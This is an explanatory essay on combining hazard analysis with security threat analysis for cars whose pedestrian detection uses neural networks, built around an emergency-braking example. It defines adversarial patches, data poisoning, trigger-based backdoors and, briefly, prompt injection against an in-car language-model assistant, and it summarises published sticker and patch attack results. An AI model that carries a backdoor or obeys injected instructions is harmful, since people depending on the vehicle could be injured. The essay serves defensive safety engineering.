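# Integrating security threat analysis with hazard analysis for AI systems

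## The vocabulary and basic procedures of safety and security engineering

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to study how a system could cause harm by accident, while security engineers use threat analysis to study how someone could make it cause harm on purpose. A car with a wireless connection and brakes that a computer can apply needs both, because someone who gains access to the software can apply the brakes.

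Systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, need both hazard analysis and threat analysis for a further reason. An attacker can often exploit the same weakness that causes the component's accidental errors. For example, if a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images misses people in a certain kind of patterned coat, it misses them whether the coat is an ordinary one from a shop or someone designed the pattern to fool the network. Co-analysis means examining accidental and deliberate causes of harm in one procedure, or in two linked ones.

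### A car that brakes for pedestrians

A car with automatic emergency braking serves as an example. A forward camera feeds a neural network that detects pedestrians. A separate radar channel measures the distance and speed of objects ahead, but it cannot reliably distinguish a person from a traffic cone. A braking controller combines the two outputs, computes the time left before a collision and commands the brakes. The driver remains in charge and can brake at any moment.

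Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) built a system of this kind, SMIRK, which runs in a simulator, and published it with its safety documentation. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, the camera network checks whether it is a pedestrian. The controller brakes only if it is, and always at full power. The US Federal Transit Administration describes a gentler sequence in a study of bus automation: a warning to the driver, then pressure in the brake lines, then a short jerk, and full braking only at the last threshold.

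The example car follows SMIRK's arrangement, so its radar protects against braking for a pedestrian who is not there. It does not protect against missing a real pedestrian, because the brakes stay off if the camera network detects nothing, however clearly the radar registers an object.

### Hazards and faults, threats and attacks

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm under some conditions, whatever its cause. The car's failure to brake for a pedestrian is a hazard, but it leads to harm only if the driver also fails to brake and the pedestrian does not get out of the way. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 defines hazards more narrowly, counting only those caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The difference matters because a missed pedestrian can result from a broken camera, a gap in the training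 data or a sticker someone has put on the lens.

An error can lead to a fault, and a fault can lead to a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a Trail of Bits report, takes its definitions of these terms from an international software vocabulary. An error is a wrong human action or a wrong state of the system, a fault is the form the error takes in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do its job within its limits. For example, an engineer types the wrong time threshold into a braking controller (error), which puts the wrong number in the code (fault), and the car later brakes too late (failure). The fault can remain in the code for years before it causes a failure.

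In security, a threat is a possible deliberate action that could damage the system or cause harm through it. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. An attack is a threat that someone carries out. For the example car, the threat is that someone replaces the camera network with a forged update, the vulnerability is that the car does not check the update's signature, and the attack is the forged update reaching a particular car on a particular day. Usage varies here too. *Towards Attack Models in Autonomous Systems of Systems* quotes a definition of threat as "the potential source of an adverse event", which does not mention intent.

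### One word, two meanings

The term "risk" causes the most trouble. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, reports that the general ISO guide for safety standards defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A security engineer can seldom estimate the probability that a person will decide to attack, and so rates how easily someone could carry out the attack. Suppose the camera network misses very few people in ordinary traffic, but a printed pattern can hide a person from it. The safety engineer may call the risk low and the security engineer may call it high, and both would be using the term correctly.

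Many safety engineers use "incident" to mean an event that could have ended in an accident but did not, such as when the car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind stops in time. Security engineers use it to mean a breach, even one that puts nobody on the road at greater risk, such as a thief copying the network's weights (the numbers set in training) from the car's memory.

The meaning of "safe" also differs, though less visibly. Zhao describes an automated vehicle whose safety case, the structured argument that it is acceptably safe, claims that the design handles every identified hazardous scenario. An attacker then bypasses the signature check and installs an update that changes a perception threshold, a security breach that defeats the safety claim.

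Many languages have a single word for safety and security. Spiekermann lists *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese and *säkerhet* in Swedish. In Chinese the word is *anquan*, and Zhao proposes keeping it for safety and using *anbao* for security in technical writing. Otherwise, reviewers who read that the forged update is an *anquan* problem may ask whether the hazard analysis was complete and never ask for a threat model.

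Researchers have also tried to clarify the vocabulary in English. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) addresses the ambiguity of "safety" and "security" in the protection of critical infrastructure, where people from many disciplines have to agree early in a design. Adach's *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats* goes further by merging terms from both fields into an ontology, a formal map of concepts and the relations between them. The resulting Hazard and Threat Ontology has 17 concepts and 49 relationships. Six concepts come from safety alone, six from security alone, and five are common to both. It equates safety's "initiating event" with security's "incident", "initiator factor" with "vulnerability", and "hazard" with "consequence". In the worked example, a single diagram shows an attacker feeding false data to the battery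 management of an electric quarry vehicle, the battery exploding and an operator being injured.

Some of the equivalences between terms fit poorly. In the battery case, the burning of the battery is both the initiator factor and the vulnerability, but a fire is an event, not a weakness that an engineer could remove. Treating a hazard as a consequence also makes it harder to distinguish a dangerous state from the harm that may follow, and hazard analysis depends on that distinction. The evaluation was limited to general quality criteria and a list of questions that the ontology's developers answered themselves, so it is unknown whether teams would find more problems with the ontology than without it. Zhao instead favours keeping the concepts separate and then studying how they interact.

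### Random and systematic faults

A random fault comes from wear, radiation or breakage in hardware. Engineers cannot predict when a given radar chip will fail, but they can measure how often chips of that type do, and adding a second chip helps because the two seldom fail at the same moment. A systematic fault enters during design or development and appears every time the same conditions occur. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Only a change to the design or the development process removes such a fault, and adding a second computer with the same software does not help because it contains the same mistake.

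The camera network's errors are closer to the systematic kind. With its weights fixed, the network gives essentially the same output for the same image. If the training images contained few wheelchair users, it may miss a particular wheelchair user every time, even though the hardware and code have no faults. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), does not cover this case well because it is limited to malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Its term for the circumstance that exposes the weakness, here a wheelchair in the road, is "triggering condition".

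Engineers nevertheless specify such networks with maximum error rates. Borg and colleagues require that SMIRK's network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and that in 99% of five-image sequences it miss no pedestrian more than once. Unlike hardware failure rates, these rates depend on how many of the pedestrians in the test images were hard to detect. Khlaaf argues that methods which assume random failure cannot uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. The rates are still useful for comparing two versions of a network on the same images, but they offer little assurance that a network will not consistently miss certain pedestrians.

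### HARA: from a hazard to a safety grade

ISO 26262 prescribes a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which engineers carry out while the system is still a concept. They list the system's functions and apply a set of guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "less than intended" and "when not requested". The Federal Transit Administration's study used this method to find 25 malfunctions for the six functions of automatic emergency braking. Applied to "brake for a pedestrian", "loss of function" yields the hazard of failing to brake for a pedestrian, and "when not requested" yields the hazard of braking when no pedestrian is there. Borg and colleagues identified the same two hazards in their workshop, calling them missed pedestrian and ghost braking.

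The engineers then combine the hazard with a driving situation. Suppose that a pedestrian steps into a town street in front of the car and the system does not brake. They rate the event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A car that hits a pedestrian at town speed can kill, so the rating is S3.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the system fails. Cars in towns meet pedestrians all the time, which gives E4.
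- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well an average driver could still avoid the harm. Borg and colleagues judged that the driver can simply brake, which corresponds to C1.

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strict the engineering must be. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that works when no rating is zero. If the three ratings add up to 10, the grade is D; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. The missed pedestrian scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so it is rated ASIL B.

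Ghost braking, where the car brakes for nobody, gets a higher grade than failing to brake for a pedestrian, only because a driver can make up for the missed braking. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of ghost braking as high and its controllability as very low, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. With S3, E4 and C3 it would reach ASIL D, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking at D and others at C. Because the driver of a car that is driving itself is not supposed to be watching the road, *SaSeVAL* (2021) rates the loss of a roadworks warning in such a car at S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. The same C3 would raise the missed pedestrian from ASIL B to D.

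The table can be applied mechanically, but the ratings that go into it require judgment. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 HARA cases from industry and had two safety engineers review each one. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Nine large language models did far worse on the same material. Their best score for the ASIL was 0.261 out of a perfect 1, and misjudged controllability was one of the main causes.

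HARA ends by setting a safety goal and assigning the grade to it. SMIRK's top-level requirement is that the system brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian on its path is imminent. This wording covers both missed pedestrians ("if") and ghost braking ("only if").

### TARA: from an asset to a security risk

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. It begins by identifying assets, which are things that could cause damage if their confidentiality, integrity or availability were lost. In the example car, the assets include the camera network's weights and the messages the network sends to the braking controller.

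The engineers write damage scenarios for each asset. One of these is the hazard from the HARA, in which the car does not brake and a pedestrian dies. A threat scenario then describes a deliberate cause, such as someone forging a software update that compromises the integrity of the weights, so that the network no longer detects pedestrians. The engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact of each damage scenario. They base the safety rating on HARA's severity classes, so S3 becomes "severe". Theft of the weights would have no safety impact, so a HARA would not list it, but its financial impact could be large.

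Next they trace the steps an attacker would need to take and rate the attack's feasibility, which depends on factors such as time, skill and access to the car. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. For the forged update, the obvious choice is to reduce the risk by having the car verify the signature of every update.

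Each procedure also depends on the other's results. Šurković and colleagues propose accounting for the attacks in the safety requirements and including the safety design in the search for attacks, because a safety mechanism can add vulnerabilities. For example, if a monitor switches off emergency braking when the camera image looks implausible, an attacker can disable the braking by making the image look implausible.

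### Attacks on learned components

Forged updates threaten any software. Learned components add attacks that go through their inputs and their training.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a learned component give a wrong output. An example would be a pattern printed on a jacket that stops the camera network from detecting the wearer. The attacker needs no access to the car's software.

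In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data before the car is built so that the trained network behaves as the attacker wants. For instance, the attacker might add images of dusk scenes whose labels leave out pedestrians.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. A network with a backdoor might detect pedestrians normally in every test but miss those who stand beside a particular yellow sign. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor.

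Prompt injection is an attack on language models, not on the camera network. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a message, and the model follows them. In a car, this would matter if a voice assistant built on a language model could change the braking system's settings.

An authorised user can deliberately misuse a system without breaking into it. A driver who is tired of false alarms might tape over the camera, or load unofficial software that makes the braking less sensitive. Martin, Bramberger and colleagues, in *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, found a comparable case in the battery system of a hybrid car. An owner with a leased battery has little reason to care how long it lasts, and might tamper with the software to force fast charging that the battery cannot handle, which could cause a fire. They argue that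 separate analyses would miss this, because the security team would concentrate on confidentiality, integrity and availability without learning which of them affect safety, and the safety team would look only for faults in the electronics.

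## How a deliberate attacker changes the assumptions of hazard analysis

A HARA depends on assumptions that hold well enough while nobody is trying to cause an accident, but an attacker can break all of them, sometimes with a single action. Engineers assume that rare situations will stay rare, separate parts will fail at separate times, past failure rates will continue, a failure will affect one car at a time, and an ordinary driver will have a fair chance to react.

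### Rare situations and the exposure rating

Engineers usually take the exposure rating from driving statistics. The German car industry's association publishes a catalogue of situations for this purpose (*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, 2020). The Federal Transit Administration used national averages but noted that a bus with a steep hill on its route is on slopes far more often than the average vehicle.

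Suppose that the example car brakes for nobody while it is on a railway crossing with a train approaching, and the software keeps the brakes on. The occupants could die and the driver has no time to do anything, so engineers rate the event S3 and C3. The grade then depends entirely on exposure. The standard's table, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) reproduces, gives these grades for S3 (QM means that ordinary quality management is enough):

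| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

Cars are rarely on a crossing with a train close by, so the engineers might choose E1, which gives ASIL A. The same braking in dense motorway traffic, with E4, gets ASIL D, although the possible injuries are the same and the driver is equally unable to avoid them.

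The lower grade is reasonable for a random failure, because it would have to happen in the few seconds when the train is near. An attacker who can trigger the braking can wait for the train. *Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, raises the possibility that false data could apply the emergency brake of a research vehicle with learned components at a chosen moment, such as in the middle of a junction. An attacker could also create the dangerous situation, for example by parking a van just beyond the crossing so that the car has to stop on the rails.

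If the engineers raise the exposure in the HARA to E4, the hazard moves from ASIL A to ASIL D and the safety team cannot overlook it. However, the exposure rating would no longer match the standard's definition, which is the probability of a situation under "normal or reasonably foreseeable vehicle use", as Wu and colleagues put it. The same reasoning would apply to every scene an attacker could arrange, so most fatal, uncontrollable hazards would end up at ASIL D and the table would no longer help the engineers prioritize them.

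Cost is a further objection. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) found that high exposure ratings were already pushing some hazards to ASIL C. It warned that unnecessarily high grades make testing more expensive and the system more complex. Some of the extra money would be spent on reducing hardware failures, which does little to stop an attacker.

The alternative is to leave the exposure at E1 and rate the attack in the TARA, with a severe impact and its own feasibility rating. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues note in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that carmakers have to carry out a TARA anyway, because United Nations regulations and ISO/SAE 21434 require one. This approach keeps the meaning of both ratings intact, and it is the better choice if the HARA entry refers to the attack. Without that reference, the safety team may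 see ASIL A and build only a light check on braking commands, while the security team assumes the check is strong.

### Averages and worst cases

The difference between the two ratings can be written as a formula. Let x be a situation, including the road, the people on it and the moment of any failure. Let P(x) be the probability of x in ordinary traffic and L(x) the expected harm if it occurs. Hazard analysis works with an average over natural situations:

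natural risk = Σ P(x) · L(x), summed over all x

An attacker does not draw situations at random. If A is the set of situations the attacker can bring about, the relevant quantity is the worst of them:

attack risk = max L(x), over all x in A

If the camera network always misses people in a particular patterned coat, and one pedestrian in a million wears it, the coat adds 0.000001 to the average miss rate. That is negligible compared with the 7% that SMIRK's requirements allow. But if an attacker can put the pattern on a victim's clothing, the miss rate for that victim is 1. The set A can also include situations that never occur naturally. A pattern that nobody has ever worn has P(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the average, but it may still be the worst case. Tests on ordinary traffic therefore cannot measure attack risk, however many images they use.

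The companion standard ISO 21448 has a separate factor for this kind of rarity, called "occurrence". According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the term refers to the probability of meeting a triggering condition, although neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 formally defines it. In the coat example, the attacker raises occurrence from almost zero to certainty but does not change exposure, because pedestrians cross the road as often as before.

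If engineers knew the probability q that someone would attack on a given trip, they could combine the two risks as (1 − q) · natural risk + q · attack risk. They can rarely estimate q, so in a TARA they rate attack feasibility instead.

Another way to avoid averaging over conditions is to assume bad ones from the start. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. It defines a hazard as a state that leads to a loss when combined with a worst-case set of environmental conditions. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, used this form of the method to study automated lane centring. Analysts using STPA can't exclude the railway crossing because it is rare. But the worst case includes every condition they can think of, whether or not an attacker could produce it, so it does little to help them rank hazards.

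### Failures that coincide, recur and spread

Safety engineers often assume that two parts will seldom fail together. In the example car, ghost braking requires the radar to detect an object and the camera network to mistake it for a pedestrian. Ordinary objects rarely cause both, but an attacker could well do it with a single life-sized photograph of a person on a metal board.

Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues observe in *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis* that redundancy is not enough if the duplicated hardware shares a vulnerability, because an attack that exploits it in one copy also works on the other. A software monitor is likewise not enough if an attacker can switch it off before starting the attack.

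A radar chip's measured failure rate also applies to the next batch, but past frequency is a poor guide to attacks. Years without an attack on a car's braking system may mean only that nobody has yet worked out how to do it. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher point out that an attacker can buy the car, study it and practise on it. Once someone publishes a working method, the rate of attacks can rise from zero within days, and if the manufacturer blocks one method, attackers look for another.

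In *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, Li, Liu and Li (2025) try to put hardware failures and attacks into one mathematical model. They describe hardware failures with the Weibull distribution, a standard model of how parts wear out, and attacks with an arrival rate of α · t^β, where t is time. When β is greater than zero, attacks become more frequent over time. They link the two with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. They prove that the probability of joint failure rises with the dependence between hardware failures and attacks. In their simulations, timely security patches lowered that probability.

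The two rates have much the same mathematical form, since the Weibull failure rate is also a power of time. Laboratory tests can supply the Weibull parameters, but nobody has comparable data for α and β, least of all for attacks that do not exist yet. The simulations therefore show the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size in a real car.

A HARA also treats a hazardous event as happening to one vehicle. A faulty chip affects one car, and even a software error present in every car causes failures only where the conditions for it arise, at different places and times. An attacker with remote access, however, can make all the cars fail in the same minute.

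Lisova and colleagues sort a system's interfaces into seven classes by how an attacker reaches them and how many systems one attack can affect. An attack that requires plugging a device into a car affects only that car. An attack through a local network may affect up to 254 systems, the limit for the type of network they assume, and an attack through a wide-area network has no fixed limit. They add that interfaces can combine, so data from a local connection may travel on to one that outsiders can reach. For example, a car's diagnostic socket becomes a remote entry point as soon as someone plugs a wireless adapter into it.

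### The driver's chance to react: the E-gas study

The controllability rating assumes that the driver is fit to drive and appropriately trained. An attacker can choose a moment when the driver is tired or looking away, or can take away the driver's means of reacting. Engineers may also count outside measures that help the driver, but the Federal Transit Administration notes that these must be independent of the system under analysis, so that no single failure affects both. Someone who has broken into the car's network may be able to reach both the system and the outside measures.

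Lisova and colleagues examined how much this matters by analysing an electronic accelerator pedal system, E-gas, once without attackers and once with them. E-gas replaces the cable between the pedal and the throttle with an engine control unit that reads the driver's input and opens or closes the throttle. They listed four hazards and analysed one, unintended acceleration on a motorway.

When attackers were not considered, the hazard was rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. Controllability was rated C1 because the driver can brake, slow the car with the engine or switch the engine off. These ratings gave ASIL B, which the analysis associated with at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or one in ten million hours.

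For the second analysis they assumed that someone who maintains the car, in a workshop or over the internet, could load altered code or data. Three things happened to the ratings:

- Severity became "S3+", a class of their own, because a remote attacker could make several cars accelerate at once.
- Exposure stayed at E4, which is already the maximum.
- Controllability ranged from C1 to C3, depending on what else the attacker could reach, since the attacker might disable the brakes first.

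The worst combination gives ASIL D, and the target becomes ten times stricter, at 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

The whole change in grade comes from controllability, because the standard's table has no row for S3+. If the brakes run on separate hardware that an intruder in the engine control unit cannot command, C1 may still be right and the hazard stays at ASIL B. Lisova and colleagues suggest partitioning the system this way. Their example also doesn't address the exposure problem, because the hazard was already rated E4, the highest exposure class. The study illustrates the method with one hazard that the researchers rated themselves, and other teams might rate it differently.

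They also acknowledge that a lower hardware failure rate does not help against malicious faults. They propose setting hardware failure rates from the ordinary safety analysis and using the higher grade to change how engineers develop the system, with layered defences, authentication and penetration tests (attempts by hired specialists to break in). They would still give each attack-related hazard an ASIL alongside its security rating, to keep all safety risks on one scale and comply with the safety standard.

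The same reasoning applies when the example car misses a pedestrian, a hazard rated ASIL B because the driver can brake. A sticker over the camera leaves the brake pedal working, so controllability stays at C1. If the attacker also blocks the pedal, controllability becomes C3 and the rating rises to ASIL D. Attacks that lead to the same hazard can therefore need different controllability ratings, which a HARA with one line per hazard does not show.

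*Controllability-aware Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for L3 Automated Driving Systems* (Laitinen, 2019) presents TARA+, a threat analysis that adds the controllability rating from ISO 26262. It is meant for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to the driver. An analysis of this kind can distinguish an attack that an alert driver could correct from one that no driver could, even when both could kill.

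### Preventing losses without knowing intent

Although intent changes many ratings, Young and Leveson, who extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec, argue that engineers can prevent losses without knowing an attacker's intent. Investigators may never find out whether a loss was deliberate, and designers control the system's design but have little control over who attacks it. Young and Leveson therefore start with unacceptable losses and the system states that could lead to them, and consider particular attackers much later. Lisova and colleagues write that the method focuses on keeping the system out of vulnerable states so that threats cannot exploit them.

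A system is likely to have far fewer vulnerabilities than possible threats, and controlling one vulnerability can stop attackers nobody thought of, including insiders. Young and Leveson illustrate this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. In their account, the controller's value for the centrifuges' speed was too low, so it commanded them to speed up when they were already at their maximum. A rule blocking this command at full speed would have protected the centrifuges from a broken sensor as well as from an attacker.

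Accidents and attacks can lead to the same losses and hazards. A car stopped on a railway crossing is in the same danger whether a programming error or a forged message stopped it. In Bloomfield and colleagues' study of a research vehicle, the hazard log lists a hardware reliability cause and a security cause under one hazard, and includes a recommendation to check that the camera is sending a live picture of good quality.

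The assumptions hazard analysis makes about likelihood fail when there is a deliberate attacker. Before judging how credible an attack on the vehicle was, Bloomfield and colleagues had to decide what kind of attacker to assume, and they chose one with sophisticated abilities and expert knowledge of the system. Assuming a less capable attacker would have lowered the ratings for the same hazards.

The argument also fails for causes, because a safeguard against an accidental cause may do nothing against a deliberate one. The camera check would notice a dead camera or a dirty lens, but it would miss someone in an adversarial coat, because the picture is still sharp and live. A checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) can detect an update damaged by a bad connection, but anyone who forges an update can compute a matching checksum, so the car needs a digital signature. STPA-Sec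 allows for this by adding deliberate actions when analysts look for causes. The argument is most convincing as advice to settle the losses and hazards together first, and then examine accidental and deliberate causes with different questions.

### Foreseeable misuse and malicious use

Safety standards already expect engineers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that ordinary habits make predictable. For example, a driver may trust the emergency braking and look at a phone, or tape over the camera to stop false alarms. Engineers can study how often drivers do such things, and can reduce them with clear warnings or fewer false alarms.

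Warnings and access checks do not stop malicious use by an authorised person. A mechanic with a legitimate diagnostic tool might load altered network weights into a customer's car to cause a crash. The mechanic wants the harm, so would ignore a warning, and has permission, so would pass an access check. Useful measures include requiring a second person's approval, keeping records that the mechanic cannot erase, and limiting what any one tool can change. Lisova and colleagues argue that hazard analysis, which traditionally covers failures and foreseeable misuse, should also cover intentional misuse. Their list of people to consider includes a company's own staff, subcontractors, competitors and journalists as well as hackers and terrorists.

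Some cases belong to both categories. The owner who tampers with the leased hybrid battery deliberately defeats a protection but does not want a fire. The tampering is foreseeable, and a clear explanation of the fire risk might persuade some owners to stop. Others would go ahead anyway, so the manufacturer also has to protect the charging limits against someone who has the car, permission to use it and plenty of time.

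## Adversarial examples as triggering conditions for perception failures

Unlike the mechanic and the owner of the leased battery, someone who prints a misleading pattern on a coat doesn't need access to the car, because the camera network processes whatever is in front of the lens. The safety standard ISO 21448 describes how glare or rain can lead to an accident. Engineers can describe the coat's effect in the same way, although the standard's scope makes it unclear who is responsible for doing so.

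### From a weakness to a hazard

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The causal chain in ISO (2022) starts with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. The affected component then produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency. If no other component compensates, the vehicle behaves hazardously, and harm can follow if someone is in its path and nobody regains control in time. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the system's low accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led it to misread the sign.

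The standard also separates weaknesses that cause hazardous behaviour on their own (single-point) from those that need a second weakness elsewhere (multiple-point). The example car brakes only when the radar and the camera network agree, so a weakness in either one can make it miss a pedestrian, while ghost braking requires weaknesses in both.

The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario, and the definition does not mention intent. A printed pattern therefore fits it as well as typical natural triggers do, such as direct sunlight blinding a camera or "ghosts" in radar measurements, both examples from *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) treats an adversarial patch near a stop sign as the triggering condition, the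 network's failure to detect the sign as the output insufficiency, and the car's failure to stop as the hazardous behaviour. The paper traces the insufficiency to brittleness, meaning that a change to the input can alter the network's answer even though the scene still means the same thing. Changes in lighting, weather and sensor noise can also expose brittleness.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. An attacker can search for the unknown hazardous scenarios, however rare they are in ordinary traffic. The attacker may also control when the failure occurs. *TPatch* (2024) describes a patch that stays harmless until an acoustic signal activates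 it, so a test drive past the patch could reveal nothing wrong.

### Why small or local changes mislead a network

A network computes its score for "pedestrian" from a very large number of pixel values. Training adjusts the network until the scores are right on the training images, but ordinary training does not directly require the score to stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly.

Suppose that changing any one pixel value by a tiny amount ε moves the score by w · ε, up or down. Random noise of that size raises the score at some values and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels out. For n values, the typical total is about w · ε · √n. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total is w · ε · n. With a million values, the coordinated change has a thousand times the effect of noise of the same size. Real networks are less regular, but the calculation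 explains why a network can pass tests with random noise and still fail on a change that a person would hardly notice.

A patch alters only part of an image but can alter that part heavily. Detectors use evidence from an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, so strong features in one place can outweigh the rest. Abrecht and colleagues cite a case in which someone pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey and the network detected a person. The network had presumably learned that guitars and people appear together, a usually helpful association. Designers do not choose such features and often cannot tell which ones a network has learned.

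### The formal definition and robust accuracy

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. Let f be the network, x₀ an image and y₀ its correct label. The permitted set B(x₀) contains every image within distance ε of x₀. An adversarial example is any image x̃ in B(x₀) for which f(x̃) ≠ y₀. In a targeted attack, f(x̃) must also equal a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

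The definition depends on how one measures distance. A common choice limits how much each pixel value can change, which suits faint changes spread over the whole image. For the coat, a better permitted set would include every image that differs from x₀ only on the coat's surface, by any amount. The pattern must also keep working as the car approaches and the viewing angle changes.

Ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy, is the share of test images that the network gets right. Robust accuracy is stricter:

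robust accuracy = share of test images x for which f(x′) is correct for every x′ in B(x)

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted set B(x) includes the original image x. Suppose a network classifies 93 of 100 images correctly, and testers find a permitted change that misleads it on 50 of those 93. Its robust accuracy is then at most 43%, since a more thorough search might find misleading changes for others. The measure averages over images, as in hazard analysis, but takes the worst case for each image, as an attacker would. Robust accuracy measured for faint pixel changes does not show how well the network handles coats or stickers, which belong to a different permitted set.

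### Physical tests on signs and cars

Early experiments focused on road signs. Between 2018 and 2022, three research groups showed that stickers could hide a sign from a detector, even when they had designed the stickers using a different detector. Their reported success rates in this harder setting averaged 51.6%, but nearly all of this work used academic models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested reproductions of the three attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They tested 30 combinations of attack, car, sign type the car could recognise, and network used to design the stickers (one of two), and ran each three times. In 28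 combinations the attack never worked. In the other two, both on the same car's stop sign function, it worked every time. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The test therefore covered the whole recognition system, from camera to dashboard, but not braking. If an attack failed in all three runs, that is only weak evidence that the car is safe from that sticker, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about one case in sixteen.

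Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars kept a sign's type and position in memory until they had passed it, even if the researchers removed the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments succeeds overall only 35% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so a 10% chance at each of the ten moments gives it a 65% chance overall. When the researchers accounted for this memory, some attacks that had scored between about 50% and 90% on the older measures fell to 6.6% or less.

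However, memory cannot explain all of their results. The car on which two attacks worked had memory, and the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function. This kind of memory also would not help much with pedestrians, because they move. A car can track a moving object through a short gap in detection, but according to Wang and colleagues, such tracking typically lasts no more than about three seconds.

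The evidence for the effect on a whole vehicle comes from simulation. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied openpilot, driver assistance software that people install in their own cars. They added between 10 and 38 metres to the network's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, using errors from earlier patch experiments rather than printing a patch. The simulated car approached slower traffic at 50 mph. Without any safety intervention, all 120 runs with a false distance ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 runs without an attack.

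Wang and colleagues tested real stickers but not braking, which Chen and colleagues tested without real stickers. Neither group tested whether a printed pattern would make a real car fail to brake for a pedestrian. An analyst can treat this sequence of events as credible but has no measured success rate for it.

### Safety or cybersecurity?

ISO 21448 does not apply to "cybersecurity threats" or to deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and its definition of misuse leaves out use intended to cause harm. An overview table in the standard assigns causes of hazards to different standards, and the adversarial coat fits two of its rows and possibly a third. The first two rows, insufficiencies of AI algorithms and effects from the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users, belong to ISO 21448. The third, attacks that exploit the vehicle's security vulnerabilities,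 belongs to ISO/SAE 21434, and it covers the coat only if a network's brittleness is a security vulnerability rather than just a limit on its performance.

Yan and Yin note that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem. This makes sense because attackers adapt to defences, and security teams have procedures for rating attackers' abilities and responding to new methods. Yan and Yin also want SOTIF work to cover adversarial robustness, and Abrecht and colleagues already include an adversarial patch in the SOTIF chain. Perception engineers have the training data and test tracks, and a better network or a second sensor may help against both glare and patches.

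Yan and Yin also suggest using some adversarial examples to simulate bad weather and sensor failures. This needs more support, because a pattern designed to fool one network may look nothing like rain, and a network that withstands the pattern may still fail in rain.

The most workable division gives each team the part it can assess. The SOTIF team records the weakness, the trigger and the car's resulting behaviour, and the security team rates how easily someone could produce the trigger. Both teams then refer to the same entry. ISO lists the 2022 edition of the standard as due for revision, so the formal boundary between SOTIF and security may change.

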